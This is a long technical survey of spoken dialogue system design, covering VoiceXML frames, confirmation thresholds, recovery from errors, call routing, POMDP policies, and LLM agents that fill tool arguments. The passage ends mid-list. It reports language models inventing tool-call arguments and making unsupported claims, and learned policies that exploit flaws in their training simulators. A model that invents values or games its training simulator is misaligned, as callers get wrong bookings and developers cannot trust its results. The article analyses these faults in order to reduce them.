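A developer who gives a language model a flight search tool describes it with a name and a list of parameters. Each parameter has a type, usually a short description, and a mark if it is required. This description is nearly the same as a frame from 1977, except that the developer no longer writes the questions. The model generates them and determines when to stop, with no separate algorithm to find the next empty slot. When the model calls the tool, it writes a value, called an argument, for each parameter.

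This removes several of the faults above. The model needs no grammar, so the caller can answer the airline question with a condition about arriving before noon. The model can drop California when the caller switches from Los Angeles to Portland. It can also return to the hotel after discussing the car without losing the dates, because they are still in the transcript.

Tool calls lose a protection that VoiceXML gets from acting on empty variables. The final block of the flight form comes after the four fields, so VoiceXML's algorithm cannot reach it while any of them is empty, unless the author writes code that jumps there. In a tool call, the arguments don't exist until the model writes them. The harness can check that a required date is present and correctly formatted, but a date the model made up passes that check as easily as one the caller gave. Developers can keep the old protection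 with an action gate, which a later section covers.

Premature calls are therefore a new fault, and they often lead to invented arguments, because a model that calls the search too early has to fill in the missing values with something. Research on training and testing agents now deals with this directly. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes a way of generating artificial conversations, including some in which the agent should ask for missing information. To create these, a model rewrites a complete request with some of the arguments left out, then adds the clarifying question and the user's answer. A second prompt has a model check the finished conversation for problems, including calls with hallucinated or placeholder arguments.

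*CAST* (2026), a method for training agents that make long series of tool calls, includes a stricter check. A model compares each argument with the record of the task so far, the domain rules and the tool descriptions, and accepts only values that appear there word for word. Under the prompt's instructions, it can't rely on common sense or typical defaults, and it must treat entries such as "N/A" or "unknown" as missing. This is probably too strict for booking flights, because a caller may say "Tuesday" when the search needs 2026-12-08, which may appear nowhere in the conversation. Older systems also converted values, but in a separate step with rules or a dictionary. A reviewer could check the dictionary before the system took any calls. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the dictionary lists SF, SFO and San Francisco as the same place.

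How readily models fill a gap depends heavily on their instructions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, measured this in question answering rather than tool calling. It gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of each question. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts it didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate also varied by subject, ranging from 40% in a scenario on family rights to 97% in one on job automation.

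One added sentence of instruction cut the rates to 0% and 6%. The smaller model then also declined to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover, which in a booking would resemble asking the caller for a date they had already given. Tool calls may be harder, because a model answering a question can say that it does not know, while a required argument has to contain something. Still, the result suggests that much gap-filling is default behavior that a developer can easily reduce by telling the model to use only what the caller has supplied.

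Old systems also ended up with values that no caller had given. A recogniser could mistake a cough for "Austin", and the slot error rate counts such extra slots as errors. Authors' rules supplied values too, as with California and probably San Jose. In a VoiceXML form, though, a value came from either the recogniser or the code, and a developer could find out which. W3C's specification has one apparent exception, a sample call in which the caller keys in 15 digits of a credit card number and the system reads back 16. The form's code could not have added a digit, so the mistake is presumably the editors'. Unlike these older systems, a language model can supply a digit that comes from neither a misheard sound nor a written rule.

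Dialogue systems have long made mistakes by carrying values over from earlier requests. The rule that copies the flight's destination into the hotel frame deliberately carries a value over, and it gives the wrong city when someone flies to Denver and stays in Boulder. VoiceXML forms tend to have the opposite problem, because they start empty and ask again for things the caller has already said. A language model agent works from the whole transcript, which doesn't mark where one request ends and the next begins. Suppose a caller books United to Denver on Tuesday for herself, then asks for a flight to Chicago for her brother. The model may reuse United and Tuesday, sometimes correctly. When it is wrong, a word-for-word check like the one in *CAST* would miss the mistake, because both values appear in the conversation. To catch it, the harness would need a separate record for each request, containing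 only the values the caller gave for that request, much like a frame.

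## Grammars, confirmations and repair: handling misunderstood input

Old telephone systems often filled frames with wrong values because their speech recognisers made mistakes. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) studied RoomLine, a Carnegie Mellon University system for booking conference rooms by telephone. Its recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong, and about 40% when the caller was not a native speaker of English. Designers of such systems restricted what the recogniser could return and had the system ask callers to confirm doubtful answers. They also had to plan for replies the system could not interpret.

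### Grammars

Developers could write the grammar for each prompt in a standard format adopted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) (Cover Pages, 2004). One of the W3C's sample forms asks whether the caller would like coffee, tea, milk or nothing. When the caller says "Orange juice", the platform replies that it did not understand, and the form asks again. The platform has registered a no-match and left the drink field empty, so the caller loses only a few seconds.

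Grammars also shut out reasonable answers. TOOT, an experimental system for train times, had seven small grammars for replies such as city names, weekdays and yes or no, plus a universal one for everything callers were allowed to say. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that its designers wrote grammars only for the answers they expected. When asked for a city, a caller might say "No, at 10:30 p.m. I want to go to New York City", which was outside the grammar because it also corrected an earlier mistake. RoomLine accepted "cancel" and "delete" for a reservation but not "erase". It also had no function for some requests, such as a room for "Monday or Tuesday". Unknown wordings and missing functions together accounted for about 30% of the replies that RoomLine could not interpret, and recognition errors accounted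 for 62%.

When a caller says something outside the grammar, the recogniser may return a different phrase that the grammar allows instead of rejecting the input. *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog* (Levow, 1998) analyses a field trial of SpeechActs, a Sun Microsystems system for checking e-mail and calendars by telephone. One caller said, "Go to message five eight six." The grammar contained only "five hundred eighty six", and the recogniser returned "Go to message fifty six", a valid phrase for the wrong message.

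Bohus and Rudnicky call this a misunderstanding, meaning that the system has the wrong interpretation. In a non-understanding, as with the orange juice, the system has no interpretation. They estimated the harm from each by relating its frequency in a call to the caller's chance of completing the task, and found that misunderstandings did 2.24 times as much harm.

That gives designers a reason to treat doubtful interpretations as non-understandings by discarding any result whose confidence score falls below a threshold. In RoomLine, this raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. About 40% of the discarded interpretations had been correct, so the threshold also made many callers repeat themselves unnecessarily.

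### When to confirm

The system can check an answer with the caller instead of accepting or discarding it outright. An explicit confirmation is a separate question, such as "Do you want to leave from Baltimore?" An implicit confirmation puts the value into the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Berlin?" Maas describes a common scheme with four bands of confidence. The system rejects answers in the lowest band, confirms those in the second explicitly and those in the third implicitly, and accepts those in the highest without confirmation.

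The best place for a threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the recogniser returns "Denver" and the probability that the caller said Denver is *p*. If the system accepts this, it pays nothing when the value is right and *E* when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it asks, it pays *T* for the extra exchange, and for now assume that the caller's answer always settles the matter. Asking is cheaper when *T* < (1 − *p*)*E*, which means that the system should confirm when

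*p* < 1 − *T*/*E*.

If a wrong city takes ten turns to correct and a confirmation takes one, the system should confirm when *p*, the probability that it has the right city, is below 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, accepting the city without asking adds two turns on average, so confirming saves one. At *p* = 0.95, accepting adds only half a turn on average, so confirming makes the dialogue half a turn longer. If a mistake took only two turns to correct, the system should confirm only when *p* is below 0.5.

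The rule also explains why systems read back a whole booking at the end. Suppose a booking has four slots, and each is right with probability 0.95, which is high enough that none is worth confirming separately. If the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time, so it is worth asking one question about the whole booking.

Confirmation does not always work. The Communicator caller who wanted Atlanta said yes to Portland. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, measured such failures with 16 Swedish speakers whom a system guided on foot through a simulated city. Users let wrong values pass 82% of the time when the system confirmed them implicitly, and failed to confirm right values 33% of the time when it asked about them. Skantze suggests that people did not recognise the purpose of the system's clipped phrases, such as "Red?", so better wording would probably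 have helped.

If users miss a fraction *f* of the errors they are asked to confirm, a confirmation saves only (1 − *f*)*E*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *T*/((1 − *f*)*E*). With *f* at 0.82 and the values of *T* and *E* above, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.44. But an implicit confirmation adds only a few syllables, so its *T* is well below one turn and it can still be worthwhile.

Skantze counted all costs in syllables and took them from recorded conversations. Mistaking the user's destination cost about 262 syllables, because the user might walk to the wrong place. Mistaking a landmark cost less, and how much less depended on how many possible locations the landmark ruled out. A mailbox ruled out 78% of them, and a building's having two storeys ruled out 12%. Solving Skantze's formulas for these three examples gives the cheapest action at each value of *p*:

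| Doubtful word | Discard it and ask again | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mailbox", as a landmark | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| "two", in "two storey building" | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |
| "ATM", as the destination | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |

At *p* = 0.8, the system should mention the mailbox in passing, say nothing about the two storeys and ask about the ATM. A single set of confidence bands for the whole conversation would treat all three the same way. Skantze did not test the rule in a live system, and the costs came from a system with hand-set thresholds, so they would change if the thresholds did.

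### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but a recogniser supplies a score, and Skantze warns against treating the score as a probability. Suppose a recogniser gives a score of 0.95 to answers that are right only 80% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts all of them and loses an average of two turns on each, when a confirmation question would have taken one. Scores that are too low also waste time. If answers with a score of 0.85 are right 97% of the time, the system spends a turn confirming each one to avoid an expected loss of 0.3 turns.

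Developers can correct this by transcribing logged calls, grouping the answers by score and counting how many in each group were right. But scores can match the true frequencies and still be of little use. If a recogniser is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.8, its scores are calibrated, but the system confirms every answer, which takes one turn each time. If the recogniser gave half of the answers 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the system would accept the first half and confirm the second, and the average would fall to 0.6 turns per answer.

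TOOT's designers set their thresholds by hand, with different values for different grammars. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) uses RoomLine's data to estimate the costs of errors, then uses those costs to set a rejection threshold for each state of the dialogue.

Litman and colleagues analysed 152 calls by 39 students to different versions of TOOT. In the version that asked narrow questions and confirmed every answer explicitly, a task took 13.4 turns and the caller made 1.3 corrections. A mixed-initiative version with implicit confirmation took 11.7 turns and 4.6 corrections. A version that left the initiative to the caller and confirmed nothing took 16.2 turns and 7.1 corrections. Callers rated the explicit version highest, at 31 out of 40 against 24 and 22, although the mixed-initiative version took fewer turns.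 The versions also differed in who led the conversation, so narrow grammars probably account for part of the result.

### Error spirals

A system that had just made a mistake was more likely to make another. In Levow's example, a caller asks SpeechActs three times for the price of AT&T shares and gets Hewlett-Packard, Data General and Hewlett-Packard again. The caller then tries "American Telephone and Telegraph", and the system replies, "Excuse me?" Across 7,529 utterances in the trial, the recogniser failed 18% of the time after a success and 44% of the time after a failure.

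Levow's explanation is that people change how they speak. Across about 300 misrecognised commands, callers' repetitions were longer and had more pauses than the originals. Some callers added syllables, saying "good-ba-aye" for "goodbye". Speaking this way helps a listener who is hard of hearing, but recognisers were trained on ordinary speech and did worse with it. In TOOT, 52% of corrections sounded over-articulated, against 12% of other turns. The recogniser got 70% of the over-articulated corrections wrong, and 52% of the other corrections.

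The gap between 18% and 44% probably overstates this effect, because the recogniser fails more often throughout a call if the caller has a strong accent or a bad line. Suppose it fails on 5% of turns for half of the callers and 45% for the other half, and that one failure doesn't affect the next turn. It would then fail after about 20% of successes and 41% of failures, which is close to what Levow found. The acoustic evidence shows that callers do over-articulate, but differences between callers could explain the whole gap between the two percentages.

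The damage also depended on the recogniser. In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, users of a simulated dictation program over-articulated even before any mistake occurred, but this had a fairly small effect on error rates. Isolated words and phrases caused more trouble, especially for one of the recognisers.

Systems also had trouble telling when a caller was correcting them. Words such as "no" or "I meant" appeared in only seven of more than 7,700 utterances in the SpeechActs data. Callers mostly repeated the command, but repetition was not always a correction, since people going through their mail say "next message" over and over. A system that missed a correction could leave its mistake in place. If it has deleted message two and the caller says, "Delete message EIGHT", it should restore message two as well as delete message eight.

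### Ten ways to recover

When a system had no interpretation at all, it usually followed a fixed sequence. It apologised and repeated the question after the first failure, gave more help after the second and transferred the caller to an operator after the third. VoiceXML had a separate event for silence, so designers could word that reprompt differently.

Bohus and Rudnicky tested how well these steps worked. They gave RoomLine ten responses to a non-understanding and had 46 people, mostly students and university staff, each try to make up to ten bookings. For about half of the participants, the system picked one of the ten responses at random each time. A response counted as a recovery if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

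| Response to a non-understanding | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Full help: where the conversation stands and what the caller can say | 58.5% |
| Brief examples of what the caller can say | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and give examples | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeat the question at greater length | 37.7% |
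| Say only that the system did not understand | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, but all three did clearly better than the bottom four. Asking the caller to repeat, probably the most natural response to script, ranked next to last. If RoomLine couldn't tell whether the caller wanted a small room or a large one, moving on meant dropping the question and offering a particular room. Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander (2012), in *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System*, likewise found that visitors enjoyed a robot tour guide more when it moved the conversation along than when it asked them to repeat themselves.

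RoomLine could move on only where there was another way to reach the same goal, whereas a flight booking always needs a destination. The recovery rate also doesn't show whether the system ever got the answer it had skipped.

For the other participants, one of the researchers listened in and chose among the same ten responses, with a second or two to decide. Native speakers completed 85% of tasks either way, but the rate for non-native speakers rose from 32% to 57%. Asking for a repetition, the researcher's most frequent choice, now succeeded 53% of the time, presumably because a person who can hear a door slam knows when a repetition will help. The result shows that a better policy existed, but not that a program could learn it, because the researcher had information that RoomLine lacked.

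### Call routing

In *How May I Help You?*, Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999) say the classifier behind AT&T's open question, "How may I help you?", was meant to act on what people actually say instead of what designers would like them to say.

The researchers collected 10,000 replies to human operators who opened with that question. Labellers assigned each reply to one of 14 call types or to a class named "other". The replies averaged 19 words and included "Hello" and a long plea for help with a call that would not go through. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues trained the system on 8,000 of them and tested it on 1,000, as reported in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*. The recogniser got only about half of the words right, but this was often enough because the classifier looked for fragments that indicated the call type, such as "the area code for".

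Riccardi and colleagues measured how often the system chose the right call type, and also its false rejection rate, the share of calls it should have handled but rejected or put in "other". False rejections did callers little harm because they went to a human operator, but AT&T lost the chance to automate those calls. Raising the threshold improved classification but increased false rejections. At a false rejection rate of 40%, recognising common phrases as units improved correct classification by 6 percentage points over a simple word model. The researchers also scored the system's two best guesses, since a dialogue manager can ask the caller to choose between them.

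Pieraccini and Lubensky wrote in 2005 that such routers were becoming the standard front end for sophisticated systems. The routers were expensive to build. *Escaping from Directed Dialogues*, an article in the trade magazine *Speech Technology*, describes developers collecting thousands of replies to the open question and labelling each by hand. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, in the same magazine, adds that software licences and professional services also cost more than for directed dialogue, but a single question replaced layers of menus.

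### When a language model replaces the grammar

A language model removes much of this work. It can treat "erase reservation" as a cancellation, accept "That is correct yes", and sort calls from a one-line description of each type. It still depends on a speech recogniser over the telephone, but requests rarely fail only because of their wording, and the no-match event almost disappears.

The no-match event also caught requests the system could not meet. Suppose a developer replaces the drinks grammar with a model, and software blocks any output except coffee, tea, milk or nothing. When the caller says "Orange juice", the model still has to return one of the four values. It might return "nothing", since the caller wants none of the drinks on offer, or it might return "tea". Either value fills the field, and the conversation goes on as if the caller had chosen it. This is a forced choice. SpeechActs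 made one when it opened message 56, but a language model can find a plausible match for almost anything, so forced choices can replace nearly all of the old no-matches.

A dialogue flow can also force a request into the closest available option. For example, a caller whose name is misspelled on a ticket may reach a node that offers only a change of flight, a cancellation or a question about baggage. "Change of flight" is the closest, so the system asks for a new date. If the caller goes along with it, they may pay a fee to change a flight they were happy with.

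RoomLine's figures give a rough idea of when this exchange is worthwhile. In Bohus and Rudnicky's model, a non-understanding has a penalty of 7.41 units and a misunderstanding 16.62. When a language model interprets a reply that the old system would have given up on, a correct interpretation avoids the 7.41 penalty and a wrong one adds 9.21 to it. The language model breaks even when it is right about 55% of the time, which is the confirmation rule with *T* = 7.41 and *E* = 16.62. A current model should easily beat that on unusual wordings. But on a request that matches no branch, a forced choice is wrong every time, and a good average over all calls can hide this. The threshold is also higher when mistakes are more serious. If a wrong cancellation is ten times as bad as saying "I didn't understand", the model has to be right 90% of the time.

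The obvious repair is to add a branch for requests that fit nothing else, like AT&T's "other" class, but the model has to use it at the right times. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, described in the previous section, adding one sentence of instruction nearly ended the models' unsupported claims, which gives some reason for optimism. However, that study used written questions about reference material. Routing a caller may be harder because a list of branches nearly always contains one that sounds close to the request.

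Developers can measure this in their own flows with the two rates that AT&T used, by counting errors separately for requests that belong on the list and requests that do not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 callers want something that is not on the list. Without an "other" branch, all 50 go down a wrong path. If a new branch catches 40 of them but also takes 2% of the 950 ordinary callers, 10 callers still go wrong and 59 go to a person. If a wrong path costs ten times as much as a transfer, the total cost falls from the equivalent of 500 transfers to 159. The branch would still lower the total cost if it wrongly took a third of the ordinary callers.

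Confirmation can also reveal that the system had to choose among options that didn't fit the request. If the system asks, "You'd like to change your flight?", the caller with the misspelled name can say no. A developer who wants to ask only in doubtful cases needs a probability from the model, and has to check the model's stated confidence against logged calls, just as with a recogniser's score.

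The old escalation ladder, which transferred callers to a person after the third failure, also needs a replacement. A system that interprets every input never registers a failure, so the count stays at zero even when the caller is making no progress. Designers also used failures to find out what to add, as RoomLine's researchers did when they learned that callers wanted to say "go back". When a flow forces every input into one of its existing choices, the logs record those requests under the wrong branch.

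A developer could count corrections and repeated requests instead. Litman and colleagues trained a program to spot corrections in TOOT from the sound of the caller's voice, the recogniser's output and the preceding turn. It misclassified 15.7% of turns, against 29% for a program that assumed no turn was a correction. A language model has the words of the whole conversation, so it should easily notice three requests in a row for the AT&T price. But if it reads only a transcript, it misses the stress on "EIGHT" and the long pauses, which in Levow's recordings often marked a correction when the words did not.

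## Learned policies: letting data choose the next action

In all these systems, a designer chose the actions and the conditions for taking them. Data played only a small part. For example, Bohus and Rudnicky used RoomLine's calls to set its rejection thresholds. From about 2000, researchers tried to have a computer work out the whole policy. They described a conversation as an optimisation problem, scored its possible outcomes and searched for the action with the best expected score in each situation.

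### Dialogue as a decision process

Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, credit the idea to Levin and Pieraccini, the same Pieraccini who later defended call flows with Huerta. The two treated a dialogue as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- States. For the flight booking, a state might record which of the four slots are full and which of them the caller has confirmed.
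- Actions. The system can ask for a slot, confirm a value, search or book.
- Transition probabilities. For each state and action, these give the chance of each possible next state. If the system asks for the date, for example, the date slot might be full after the reply 85% of the time.
- Rewards. Each action in each state earns a number, which can be negative.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If something from earlier in the call matters, the designer has to include it in the state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

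E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and *γ*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less, which favours short calls.

Designers usually subtract a little for each turn and add a lot for success. In one Cambridge system, a successful dialogue earned 20 points and each turn cost one. Suppose that under this scheme the recogniser has returned "Denver", which is right 80% of the time, and only the booking remains. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points on average. Confirming costs one point. The caller then says yes 80% of the time, and the system books and earns 20. Otherwise it spends another point asking for the city again, and is back where it started with a new answer that is 80% likely to be right. If *V* is the value of being in this position, then

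*V* = −1 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−1 + *V*),

which gives *V* = 18.5. Confirming is therefore better than booking at once, provided that callers always answer the confirmation correctly. The calculation applies an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957, in which the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)].

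For a small problem, a computer can solve Bellman's equation for every state at once. The equation calculates the penalty for an error from everything that could happen afterwards, whereas the confirmation rule with *T* and *E* compares one question with a fixed penalty.

### Belief states

An MDP assumes that the system knows its state, but a recogniser may have returned Austin when the caller said Boston. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the caller's goal is hidden, and the recogniser's output is only evidence about it. The system maintains a belief state, which is a probability for each thing the caller may want, and updates it after every reply:

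*b*′(*s*′) = *η* · P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum carries the old probabilities *b*(*s*) forward and allows for a caller who changes their mind. The term before it is the chance that the recogniser would output *o* if *s*′ were true. The factor *η* rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a caller wants either Austin or Boston, with equal probability, and doesn't change their mind. The recogniser outputs "Austin" with probability 0.6 if the caller wants Austin and 0.3 if they want Boston. When it outputs "Austin", the update gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Austin and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for Boston. Dividing each by their total gives 0.67 and 0.33. If the system asks again and gets a second "Austin", the products are 0.40 and 0.10, and the probability of Austin rises to 0.8. A third would raise it to 0.89, since each "Austin" doubles the odds. A system that judges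 each result separately and rejects anything below 0.7 would discard the first two.

The update can also use the recogniser's lower-ranked guesses. Suppose the recogniser scores the user's first reply as Boston 0.5, Austin 0.4 and Houston 0.1, and the second as Houston 0.5, Austin 0.4 and Boston 0.1. If the three cities were equally likely to begin with, multiplying the scores puts Austin at 62% and the other two at 19% each, even though Austin never came first. Young and colleagues describe this as rewarding the user's persistence. The update could have helped the SpeechActs caller who asked three times for the AT&T share price, as long as AT&T appeared in each list. If it didn't, the update would have made the system more certain of Hewlett-Packard, which came first twice.

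The calculation also assumes that the recogniser's errors are independent. If a caller's accent makes "Boston" sound like "Austin" every time, the second result adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.67.

A POMDP policy chooses an action using all these probabilities, not just the single most likely state. This makes the problem much harder to solve. Young and colleagues estimate that even a moderate-sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, so researchers used approximations. Some tracked only the most likely goals, and others treated the slots as nearly independent. One common learning method still needed about 100,000 dialogues to train a policy. The Pittsburgh bus information line, which researchers used as a test bed, took more than five years to receive 130,000 calls, and few callers would put up with a half-trained system. Most researchers therefore trained policies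 on a user simulator, a program that generates plausible user replies from a goal and the conversation so far. A second model adds recognition errors.

### Trials against hand-written managers

One of the Cambridge experiments that Young and colleagues survey compared three dialogue managers for tourist information in a fictitious town. The first followed hand-written rules and used only the recogniser's top result. The other two tracked beliefs, one with a hand-written policy and the other with a learned one. The researchers ran 5,000 simulated dialogues at each of several error rates. When errors were rare, all three systems received about the same reward. As errors increased, both belief-tracking systems did better than the first, and the one with the learned policy did best. The comparison separates the benefit of tracking beliefs from the benefit of learning the policy well, but it used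 only simulated users.

Real callers tried such systems in the summer of 2010. Four teams had built systems for the Pittsburgh line, which answered calls from the public when the call centre was closed. Black, Burger and colleagues, in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, report a laboratory test, in which speech researchers called with set tasks, and then a live test, in which the three most stable systems each served the public for 14 days. A call succeeded if the system gave the right bus times or correctly said there was no such bus. Young and colleagues identify the first system in the table as the hand-written baseline and the other two as POMDP-based.

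| System | Success in the laboratory | Success with real callers | Word error rate with real callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written baseline | 64.9% | 60.3% | 43.8% |
| Second POMDP-based system | 89.4% | 64.6% | 42.5% |
| AT&T's POMDP-based system | 74.6% | 71.9% | 35.7% |

AT&T's lead of almost 12 points over the baseline is far larger than chance would explain, but the second system's four-point lead is not, given the standard errors. Both newcomers did better than the baseline when recognition was poor, though their teams had built them quickly and the baseline had been refined for years. The laboratory test ranked the systems in the wrong order. The second system won it easily, then scored 25 points lower with real callers.

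The winning system, however, had a hand-written policy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams explains that AT&T's system used directed dialogue, as most commercial systems did. Its statistical part was the belief state. Williams checked 4,085 replies to see whether the most probable value in the belief state was right more often than the recogniser's top result.

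| Slot | Replies | Recogniser's top result correct | Belief state's top value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,520 | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Location | 2,235 | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Date | 173 | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Time | 157 | 51.0% | 40.1% |

Overall, tracking lost 52 more correct answers than it gained. Much of the damage came from the starting probabilities for locations, which the team had based on the number of bus stops. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and started at 0.018, while the airport had one stop and started at 0.00079. Many callers wanted the airport, but the evidence for it had to be about 23 times as strong as the evidence for downtown before the two were rated equally likely. Bugs in the confidence scores also hurt results. In *A Critical Analysis Of Two Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems In Public Use*, Williams later found that tracking also helped in some cases and hurt in others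 in a second public system. The main causes of the harm included inaccurate estimates, poor confidence scores, and correlated recognition errors, which were also the weakness in the Austin calculation.

Better guesses about the slots therefore can't explain why AT&T won. The belief state may have helped AT&T's system decide when to ask again, but Black and colleagues think its directed questions probably contributed to its lower word error rate. Callers averaged 1.63 words per turn with AT&T's system and more than two with the others. The live test is reasonable evidence for a directed flow with a belief state inside it, but it provides little evidence about learned policies.

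### Simple rules in the tracking challenge

Researchers could compare methods of belief tracking more easily by running each one on recordings of the same calls. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Williams, Raux and colleagues, 2013) released 15,000 dialogues between people and computers in a standard format and received 27 entries.

*A Simple and Generic Belief Tracking Mechanism* (Wang and Lemon, 2013) estimates what the user wants with five rules and no training data. When the recogniser reports a value with confidence *p*, the first rule raises that value's probability from *b* to 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*), so two reports of "Austin" at 0.6 raise its probability from 0 to 0.84. The second rule lowers the probability when the user denies a value. The third raises or lowers it when the user answers yes or no to a confirmation question. The fourth treats a value as certain if the system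 confirms it implicitly and the user doesn't object. The fifth drops any request that the system has said it can't meet.

On all four test sets, the rules were more accurate than taking the recogniser's top result. On two of them, the rules also beat most of the 26 learned trackers. One of these sets came from a changed version of the system that had supplied the training data, and the other had little training data of its own. One team's learned trackers beat the rules nearly everywhere, and many other trackers beat them on the fourth set, which came from a system that none of the training data covered. Wang and Lemon had expected rules to do best on that set, but the system's recogniser gave high confidence scores to many wrong results, and the rules relied on those scores.

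The rules were much worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, which a system has to do when deciding whether to confirm. The fourth rule also looks risky, because Skantze's users left most wrong values uncorrected in implicit confirmations. But it seems to have done little harm, since the rules did well on the test set where 94% of dialogues contained such confirmations.

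The result also held up in later rounds. Fix (2015) reported in *YARBUS* that another simple rule-based tracker compared favourably with earlier entries in the second and third challenges. Learned trackers improved as well. According to Williams, Raux and Henderson in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*, one key advance was the move from generative models, which describe how a user's goal produces the recogniser's output, to discriminative models, which learn to predict the goal directly from that output.

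### Paek's objections

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, published four years before the Pittsburgh test, Tim Paek of Microsoft Research asked whether commercial developers could use learned policies. Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from rewards. Paek considered them the best hope of automating dialogue management, but thought they were probably not ready for practical use.

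Designers choose the rewards by intuition, but the policy is very sensitive to them. In the Denver example, if a correct booking earns *R* points, booking at once is worth 0.8*R* and confirming is worth *R* − 1.5, so confirming is better only when *R* is above 7.5. A developer who picks 5 instead of 20 gets a policy that never asks callers to confirm, perhaps without realising it.

Researchers replied that a program could learn the reward too, from calls that users had rated. *From research to industry* describes how a team at the French telephone company Orange did this with 1,734 dialogues about scheduling appointments. But the ratings may be unreliable. Young and colleagues point out that some users say the system gave them everything they wanted just to be polite, and others say it didn't because they expected the impossible. A hang-up is just as hard to interpret, because the caller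 may have got the answer or given up.

Paek also objected that people still designed the state space by hand. Existing systems used only a few variables, and researchers had not agreed on a set that would work for every task. If a developer found after launch that the policy should also depend on whether a trip was for business, adding that variable meant relearning the entire policy. Researchers at Orange later wrote an algorithm that built a compact set of states from recorded calls. It produced fewer than 20 typical states, so a designer could read through them and see what the system would do in each.

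Companies' main objection was probably that a developer cannot easily correct a single action. If a client complains that the system asks for the airline too early in one kind of call, the developer of a scripted call flow can move one node. In a learned policy, the action depends on the rewards, states and transition probabilities together, so changing any of them may alter the system's behaviour elsewhere. According to Paek, developers already preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models because they could predict what a change would do. As a partial answer, Paek noted that editing a learned policy makes it less than optimal for its data, but that this hardly matters to a developer who only wants a first draft.

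Paek's final objection was that researchers often tested policies on the same simulated user they had trained them on. Paek called this essentially cheating, and cited an experiment in which policies trained with a poor simulator did well on that simulator and failed on a better one. The comparisons were also often unfair to hand-written systems, because nobody had tuned those to earn the same reward. Young and colleagues, who worked on learned policies themselves, largely agreed. They wrote that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting a simulator's inconsistencies, and recommended training and testing on different simulators. Later methods needed fewer dialogues, and one group trained a policy directly with people.

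In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008), Paek and Pieraccini set out what researchers needed to know about commercial deployment if they wanted to influence how industry worked. Putois, Laroche and Bretier drew on that article in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (2010) when they wrote that developers rejected fully automatic design as a black box they couldn't control.

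Putois and colleagues at Orange had their system learn much less. It handled faults on French landlines and booked visits by technicians. The designers drew an ordinary call flow, but at some points they wrote several alternatives, such as offering the caller an appointment or asking when the caller was free. The program learned only which alternative to use. It earned 30 points for an appointment and 10 for a transfer to a person, and lost one each time it failed to hear or understand the caller. With random choices, 51% of calls ended in an appointment, and after learning, 70% did. Offering a time worked better than asking for one, because callers who had to suggest a time hesitated and talked to other people in the room. Designers could understand this result and apply it elsewhere. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and a good designer might have chosen the same alternatives from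 the start.

Even so, according to Orange's later account, learning remained very rare in the industry. Developers put robustness, readability and easy maintenance ahead of performance, and still preferred simple systems even when learned ones had halved the number of failed dialogues. This preference is easy to defend, since developers have to explain failures to the client and repair them, and an average improvement doesn't help them do either.

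### Bellman language models

A language model agent chooses its action anew at every turn, so neither a designer nor a solver has written down its policy. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, argue that agents face the same decisions repeatedly. They compute the best action for each recurring situation in advance and run the result as a controller around the model, a combination they call a Bellman language model.

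Their main test is the telephone support part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. Suppose a customer can't send picture messages. Roaming may be off while the customer is abroad, the phone may be in airplane mode, or it may accept only the older 2G network. Several of these may be true at once. The method has four steps:

1. Simple rules read logged conversations and record a few facts, such as the kind of problem, which checks remain and whether messages now work.
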